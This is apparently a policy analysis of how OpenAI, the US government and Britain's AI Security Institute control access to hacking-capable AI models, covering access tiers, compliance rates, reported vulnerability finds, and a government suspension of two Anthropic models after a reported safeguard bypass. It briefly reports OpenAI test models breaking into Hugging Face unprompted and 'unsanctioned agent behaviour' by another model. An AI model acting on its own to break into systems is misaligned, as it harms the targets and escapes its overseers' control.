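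Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular employees or projects. Users must then select it when they make a request. Their access depends on both the model and the tier. The table is based on OpenAI's help page as of 30 November 2026.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard blocks | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
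| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard blocks | Standard blocks, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard blocks | Standard blocks | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. The supplier of the hospital's booking system, for example, could use Daybreak to check its own code but not to offer its clients a scanner. OpenAI refers companies to a separate partner programme if they want to serve customers.

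OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and customers that have arranged it separately must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. The model accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

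OpenAI is less clear about how it withdraws access. Its rules forbid attacks without permission and work that exceeds it, but the help page describes no warning, hearing or notice for a member suspected of breaking them. OpenAI can also restrict users without expelling them. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk.

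### The same request at each tier

In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI showed how its models responded to two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a flaw in a popular web framework, which the framework's makers had already published. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help, such as a tool to check whether a system was running an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the demonstration.

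The second request was to try the exploit on a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and tested it on a vulnerable service set up for the purpose. The request contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack the live system, so any assurance of that had to come from OpenAI's earlier vetting and its monitoring.

For the August launch, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, including combining exploits and getting around login checks. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue complied with 2.0%. Under Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

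Blue barely changed the result because OpenAI both runs filters around the model and trains the model itself to refuse. Blue removes the filters, which helps with everyday defensive work, but the model still refuses nearly all the requests in this test. OpenAI picked these requests to show the difference, so the figures do not indicate how often Blue users are refused in ordinary work. They also measure willingness rather than skill. In another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

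OpenAI also published an example prompt asking for a tool that could get past a computer's protections and read login data stored by a browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Professional testers sometimes need such a tool, but in February OpenAI had used stealing credentials as its example of a clearly malicious request. At the Red tier, the difference between professional testing and credential theft is whether the user has permission, which the model usually cannot check.

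### What the cyber models found, and who has confirmed it

The best-documented find is CVE-2026-15903, a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers, which could let a malicious web page read or overwrite memory. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found this flaw and a second one that could be combined with it to escape V8's internal barrier. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google. OpenAI described them publicly after Google released a fix.

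Google's release note, written by Yip (2026) and reproduced in *CHROME 2026 07 16*, rates the flaw as high severity and credits OpenAI's code-scanning tool, Codex Security, with reporting it on 6 July. Red Hat's *Bug 2503095 (CVE-2026-15903)* (2026) identifies the Chrome version that fixed it and notes that an attacker's code would still have run inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the browser. These records confirm the flaw, its severity and who reported it, but not which model found it, and they don't mention the second flaw.

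Google has credited Codex Security with at least three more flaws in Chrome. Google (2026) lists one, found jointly with a researcher at Calif.io, among 370 security fixes in a single July release. Google (2026) lists another in V8, and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists a third elsewhere in the browser. Google reported most of the flaws in these releases itself. It fixed more than 1,400 Chrome flaws between April and late July, according to ThaiCERT's *Chrome Releases Patch for Multiple Critical Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026), so OpenAI's confirmed share is small.

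Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's larger claims from August. It said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. OpenAI did not name the products, presumably because the flaws were still unpatched, so nobody can look for matching CVE records.

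According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which relays Channel NewsAsia, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated as high severity and began to release fixes for. The model also reportedly helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and OpenAI sent developers details of 304 critical findings with proposed repairs.

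The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had been told of all the flaws and had patched them. This is hard to reconcile with UA.News, which describes Mozilla's repairs as just beginning and mentions reports to Linux developers on only 304 findings. UA.News also puts the cost of the bug hunt at $1.2 million, citing TechCrunch. If all of that was spent on Linux, each previously unknown flaw cost about $2,040 to find, not counting the time maintainers spend on checking and repairs.

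### Who received Astra's full capabilities

OpenAI had to decide what to do with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was also its most capable at hacking so far. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

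On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. In a test on 20 recent V8 flaws, the model had found two zero-days that were not part of the exercise and used them in an exploit. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the maintainers. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI decided it could still release the model because its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had filters and monitoring to catch such requests.

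OpenAI gave the full capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for critical infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme, and OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI defined the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, judged the safeguards and chose the testers.

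OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow. By 30 November, Blue users had it only if their organisation also had Red approval, which ruled out individual members. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was available only through Red. OpenAI had good reason for caution, because in July models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, without anyone telling them to. Vetting users does not prevent that kind of accident, and OpenAI responded separately with more monitoring and better-isolated test systems. Still, the reduction in refusals for Blue's many members now applies mainly to models that are no longer OpenAI's most capable.

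### What outsiders can check

OpenAI tells applicants a good deal about how to apply, but its help page gives no figures for applications, refusals or withdrawals of access, and no way to appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, tells refused applicants that they can try again after seven days. Approved users can ask OpenAI's support staff about a defensive request that was blocked by mistake, but this doesn't help people who were never given access.

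The available numbers are too vague to show how selective the programme is. OpenAI spoke of "thousands" of individual defenders in April and "thousands" of security professionals in November. UA.News reports that OpenAI has seen more attempts at misuse, but it gives no figure and does not separate Daybreak members from the public. A count of approved accounts that OpenAI later suspended for abuse would be especially useful, because wide access is only safe if such cases are rare or OpenAI catches them early. OpenAI could publish this count without revealing any flaw or any member's name.

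OpenAI also has a commercial interest in whom it admits. Forlini reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. The rule that no contract guarantees access gives some protection against customers buying their way in, but only OpenAI can check whether it follows the rule.

### Many users or few

The strength of OpenAI's original approach is that OpenAI doesn't have to predict who will be attacked. In July, while Hugging Face was responding to the break-in, it asked Anthropic's models for help. They refused, so it turned to an openly available Chinese model. A company under attack can't wait two weeks for approval. Wide access lets people get approved before they need it, including those at organisations too small to be on anyone's list of critical partners.

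Wider access also lets in more malicious users. If, for illustration, one in every 1,000 approved users were malicious, a group of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including one, while a group of 5,000 would probably include about five. Better identity checks would catch only those using false identities.

How much this matters depends on what those five people could do with their access. If OpenAI's 2.0% figure is a fair guide, Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol would give them little help with a sophisticated attack, and OpenAI would have their names. But even one of them might be able to cause serious damage with GPT-6 Cyber. That is a good reason to admit many people to the lower tier and few to the higher one, and OpenAI and Anthropic both now do roughly that, having started from opposite positions.

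The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This complaint grows stronger as those models improve, and it is strongest for independent researchers. They cannot get Red however good their record, while an approved company can give it to staff whom OpenAI has never assessed individually. Letting individuals apply for Red, with the same security key and closer monitoring, would fit the principle OpenAI set out in April better than the current rule does.

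## US government control over who may use the models

In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already shared with about 50. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, officials objected on grounds of national security, and because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and still provide the capacity the government wanted for itself. Anthropic did not say at the time whether it would challenge the government's authority to limit access to the preview.

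On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for review before releasing them. On 12 June the government issued a binding directive that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models it had already released.

### Section 3 of the executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is Executive Order 14409, an instruction from President Trump to federal agencies. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. A model that passes a threshold on the benchmark is a "covered frontier model".

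The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure.

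Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to some banks and software makers on 1 October. It can first ask the government whether the model is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access from 1 September, under terms that protect its secrets and limit what the government may do with the model. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision and no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part. It also gives officials no power to stop the release because of what they find.

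The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners", so the government gets the model before the vetted defenders as well as the public. News reports often describe the period only as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer two days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period was 90 days in a previous draft and that an early version would have made the review mandatory.

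The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It gives only their purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Anthropic had chosen most of its June partners for their enormous reach, so the government could fill a gap by helping small operators. But the order does not give rural hospitals a way to apply or require any developer to serve them.

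There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them to avoid review, and the tasks might reveal real methods of attack. The choice of the NSA is harder to defend, because part of its job is to break into foreign computers, and a model that finds zero-days would be very useful for that. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a submitted model but leaves the details to the framework.

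The Commerce Department already had a civilian alternative, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, NIST, announced that CAISI had agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes CAISI as the government's main AI testing unit and says it shares information about models' capabilities with the public. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST's director.

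Section 3 ends by barring its use as authority for a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. This bar applies only to section 3, and under section 5 agencies keep any powers that other laws give them. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that disputed the NSA's decision or a hospital left off the list could not rely on the order to sue.

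### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been ready on time but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

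Officials did not let the companies at the briefing scan or photograph the document, so even they had to work partly from memory. Most of what outsiders know about the document comes from unnamed people who attended the briefing or heard about it.

The people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) say the framework covers closed models (those users can't download and run themselves) with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. The document defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". That may be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk to officials regularly, but it's little help to a smaller company deciding whether to delay a launch.

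The framework does not cover models that anyone can download, so a developer could publish one with the same hacking abilities as a covered model without a review. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to add them later. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the excluded models include the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some developers of open models also feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

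During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the rule would limit a company's use of a powerful model before release, which earlier proposals often missed. But officials also told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible, so the rule would not cover the months of testing before then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running an unreleased model in a test of this kind.

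Who joined is less clear. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies as attending the August meeting. Nolan adds Google and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

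The clearest evidence of participation comes from OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release and that OpenAI "of course" took part, although it did not have to. He called the process productive, but outsiders can't tell from that whether officials asked for any changes. Google gave the government early access to its model 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, but before officials had finished the framework.

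Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding "how the program works". His distinction seems right, because officials could publish the steps, the deadlines, who is responsible and the limits on government use without revealing any of the benchmark's tests.

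On 7 August the US legal advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the complete framework with the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It also sent requests to several other agencies. The White House science office replied that it couldn't accept requests sent as attachments and asked the group to paste its request into an email. In a court filing of 1 September, Protect Democracy (2026) said that none of the agencies it was suing had ruled on its request for faster handling.

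### Eighteen days without Fable

The directive of 12 June concerned Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government had helped Anthropic and others test the safeguards that block the model's use for hacking.

The letter arrived on a Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic did not mention being given any time to prepare or respond. It announced the same day that it was turning off both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

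The only legal basis Anthropic mentioned was an export-control directive that cited "national security authorities". Export controls let the government forbid the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. They can also apply inside the United States, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of these controls against AI models.

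Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and an ordinary account doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. A company may also share one account among staff from many countries, or build the model into a website that anyone can visit. Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports at a few partner organisations, but it could hardly have done so for all its customers in one evening.

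Both models were unavailable for two weeks. On 26 June Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Officials can check a short list of customers far more easily than the general public, which may explain why the release began with the model that was best at hacking.

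The government withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The return was in effect conditional on this work, but other developers could learn little from it about how secure a model must be to avoid a similar directive.

### The arguments over the suspension

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported growing concern at the time that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

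On those facts, there is a reasonable case for a quick suspension. Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using similar abilities. Officials could not know whether someone who had found one gap would soon find a wider one, and Anthropic itself thought somebody would eventually find a way to unlock a broad range of hacking. A suspension can be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital. Officials might also have left details out of the letter to keep the method from spreading. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to judge its own safeguards favourably.

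Anthropic replied that the evidence did not justify recalling the model. It had received only a verbal account of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone had used the bypass to find a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a bypass that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model that resists every bypass attempt, so it tried to keep bypasses narrow or hard to find, and stored customers' data for 30 days to catch abuse. It said that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

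The dispute is over how much can be inferred about a model's other weaknesses from one small gap. If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, this gap gave attackers almost nothing new. That is weaker evidence that the next gap would be as harmless, because a wider one in Fable could expose abilities that GPT-5.5 may not have. For the same reason, the government could hold Fable to a stricter standard than other models without stopping every release, but developers would need to know that standard in order to meet it.

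Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. This objection applies even if officials were right about the danger.

A rule based on nationality was also a poor match for the reported problem, because an American criminal could use a gap in the safeguards as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule exactly, the American criminal would have kept access while a Canadian engineer at an Ohio hospital lost it. Anthropic's foreign employees would also have lost access, even though some of them might have helped to close the gap. Export controls were quick to use, but Congress did not design them for recalling a consumer product with a security problem.

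The government suspended Fable even though it had helped to test the model before launch. The voluntary framework gives other developers no more certainty, because section 5 leaves the government's other powers intact. A company could give the NSA its full 30 days, release the model and still receive a directive the following week.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced its limited release, OpenAI said it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had asked the company to stagger the release because of security concerns. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer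 by customer". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

If Altman described the arrangement accurately, it gave the government more control than section 3 of the order does, under which a developer and the government choose trusted partners together. By his account, officials approved each customer, so in practice the government ran the limited release, even though OpenAI owned and operated the model. OpenAI had argued in April against deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, but it let the government do so for 13 days.

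OpenAI could have refused. But its main rival had lost two products in one evening two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same result, even without a threat from officials. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later called the administration's approach a "de facto licensing regime". The phrase overstates what the order permits but describes OpenAI's position in June fairly well.

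Approving customers one by one can work for a few dozen large companies, but it would be very slow for the thousands of individual defenders in OpenAI's own access programme, who are also the least likely to have a contact in Washington.

### What the government added and what it lacked

The directive forced Anthropic to withdraw a model within hours, which showed that the government could overrule a developer. Jessica Ji had questioned whether AI companies should decide who gets access, but analysts, refused applicants and worried software makers can only ask a company to reconsider. The government can also act for people who are not the developer's customers, such as patients at a hospital that an attacker might target. Voters can hold a president responsible in a way they can't hold a company's chief executive.

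In other respects, the government treated Anthropic much as Anthropic can treat members of its Cyber Verification Program, whose rules describe no hearing for members who lose access. In June, Anthropic lost the right to offer two models after a government letter that, by its account, lacked specifics. The stakes were much higher in Anthropic's case because the decision affected hundreds of millions of users.

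Anthropic described no formal way to contest the directive and said only that it was working to restore access. Its options in court may have been limited. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for such controls, from ordinary judicial review. If the directive rested on that act, most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision would not have applied. The models returned after Anthropic worked with the government that had suspended them.

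Published criteria matter especially when a government and a company are already in conflict. Shortly before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies that quarrel with the administration. Without a published standard for the June directive, outsiders could not check whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way. Officials had a plausible security reason for the directive, and the Pentagon dispute does not prove that it was retaliation.

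An emergency power could be more transparent than this. The government could suspend a model at once, give the developer confidential written reasons within a few days, and let a judge or panel with security clearance decide whether the suspension should continue. It could later publish a short version of the reasons. These steps would not delay action in a real emergency, and they would give the developer a way to present evidence that officials had misread a test.

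Congress has not created such a process. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight of powerful models in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". On 4 October Trump created a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the group is considering requiring developers to report incidents. Officials would then learn more about what models do after a company starts running them, but the requirement would not give developers a way to contest a suspension or hospitals a way to ask for access.

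## Britain's AI Security Institute: government testing by agreement

The US government could order Anthropic to withdraw a model because Anthropic is an American company. Britain has no major AI developer, so it mostly has to ask companies to cooperate. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, usually before release. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

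AISI has no say in who else may use a model. It can tell ministers and the public how dangerous a model is, but only if it can get access to it.

### What the developers have agreed to

The Indian Express reports that developers voluntarily agree to give AISI their models before deployment so that its staff can assess the models' capabilities and risks. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" to have Mythos and Fable before their release.

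AISI has no legal power to demand a model. When asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a health regulator might examine how a hospital uses a model, but nobody would have to approve the model itself. AISI can't stop a release either. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers not to release systems they could not adequately control, but he could not compel them.

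AISI publishes findings that developers might prefer to keep quiet. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions AISI's blog post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. This is some evidence of independence, since a tester that needs a developer's goodwill to get the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

AISI can test a public model without a special agreement. On 23 July, it published an assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched a week earlier. AISI worked on the assessment with CAISI, its US counterpart. When AISI tests a public model, though, the developer's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and attackers may already be using it.

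### The simulated attack

In April, AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers count how many steps the model completes and how often it completes all 32.

In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that no public model could finish a simulated attack on a company. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the best one completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. Mythos Preview then completed both of AISI's multi-stage simulations.

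The July assessment shows that others followed quickly. On a network of this kind, where a full attack takes 32 steps, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the cabinet minister Liz Kendall used AISI's findings about the model in an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, down from eight. Kendall urged boards to discuss cyber risks regularly and rehearse their response to an attack.

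The main benefit of testing by agreement is that it let ministers warn businesses on the strength of their own scientists' work, without relying on the word of a company with a product to sell. But the simulated network was weakly defended, and the July comparison ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, so neither result shows that a criminal with an ordinary account could break into a well-defended company. The government also cannot learn from such a test which flaws a model has found in the software British hospitals use.

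### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies an outside tester's access by what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses and how long the tester has. It combines the first two criteria into three access levels.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer discloses | When it might suit |
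|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values and train the model further on their own data | Substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive information, such as full reports of the developer's own tests | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

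Running a model without its safety filters, as AISI and CAISI did in July, goes well beyond what ordinary customers can do, but this taxonomy still counts it as black-box access. Testers with deeper access can find abilities that no prompts would reveal, for example by retraining the model or examining its internal activity. Mythos Preview seems a natural candidate for the deepest level of access because it could complete attacks that no earlier model could.

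Developers have reasons to be wary of giving testers access. A tester who can see a model's internals might be able to reconstruct parts of it, and a leak of the tester's notes could show attackers how to get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and having testers sign confidentiality agreements.

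Time is often the tighter limit. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

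Testing a model only a few times can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model can finish the simulated attack once in ten attempts on average. If AISI has time for only three attempts, there is a 73% chance that all of them fail. With ten attempts, that chance falls to 35%. But longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

### Autumn 2026: access lost and regained

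Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although the *Financial Times* reported that similar US organisations had received it. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the company did not explain why. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a retelling of the story by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for AISI to be left out, but had no confirmation.

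AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter suggests that Anthropic had not singled Britain out, but it also means that Britain's long-standing agreement got it no more access to this model than countries without an agreement had.

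In a letter of 7 September, Byrne's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting with AISI was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Such delays make it harder for Parliament to check what the testing agreements achieve.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified this by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If that is accurate, AISI could still test models after US authorities had done so, which would explain how it was able to test Astra, a model US officials had also reviewed. But if US officials took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the developer released the model the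 next day, AISI would have no time to test it before release.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg described this as a reversal of US policy. *The Telegraph* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only Gemini, and the September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that either company was sharing new models again. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, however, reports that AISI again had access to major US models before release.

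Reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Searching the government's own systems

Britain also uses frontier models to look for flaws in public-sector software. Staff used these models in internal hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to find more than 400 flaws, which the government says it then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Narayan gave a larger figure for two pilot schemes, but news reports differ on what it counts. ITPro says the pilots helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. NDTV Profit says they identified more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities, and that officials were working to patch them faster. This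 is a much weaker claim, because some potential vulnerabilities may turn out not to be real. The 1,000 may also include the 400 found in the hackathons.

Narayan said in the same speech that the time to fix identified weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. He credited the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service, so the fall is not evidence of what frontier models can do. In all these figures the government is reporting on its own work, as Anthropic and OpenAI do on theirs.

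If the fall in repair time is real, it may matter more than the number of flaws found. Anthropic's partners have shown how easily flaws can be found faster than they are repaired. A government has an advantage because it can order its own staff to install a patch. It has less control over flaws in something like the hospital's free software library, which it must report to the maintainer and then wait for a fix like everyone else.

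The need for speed became clearer in the autumn. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

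AISI's agreements do not settle whether Britain can keep using the best models to find software flaws. Britain could have permission to test a model before release without permission to run it every day on hospital systems, or the reverse.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

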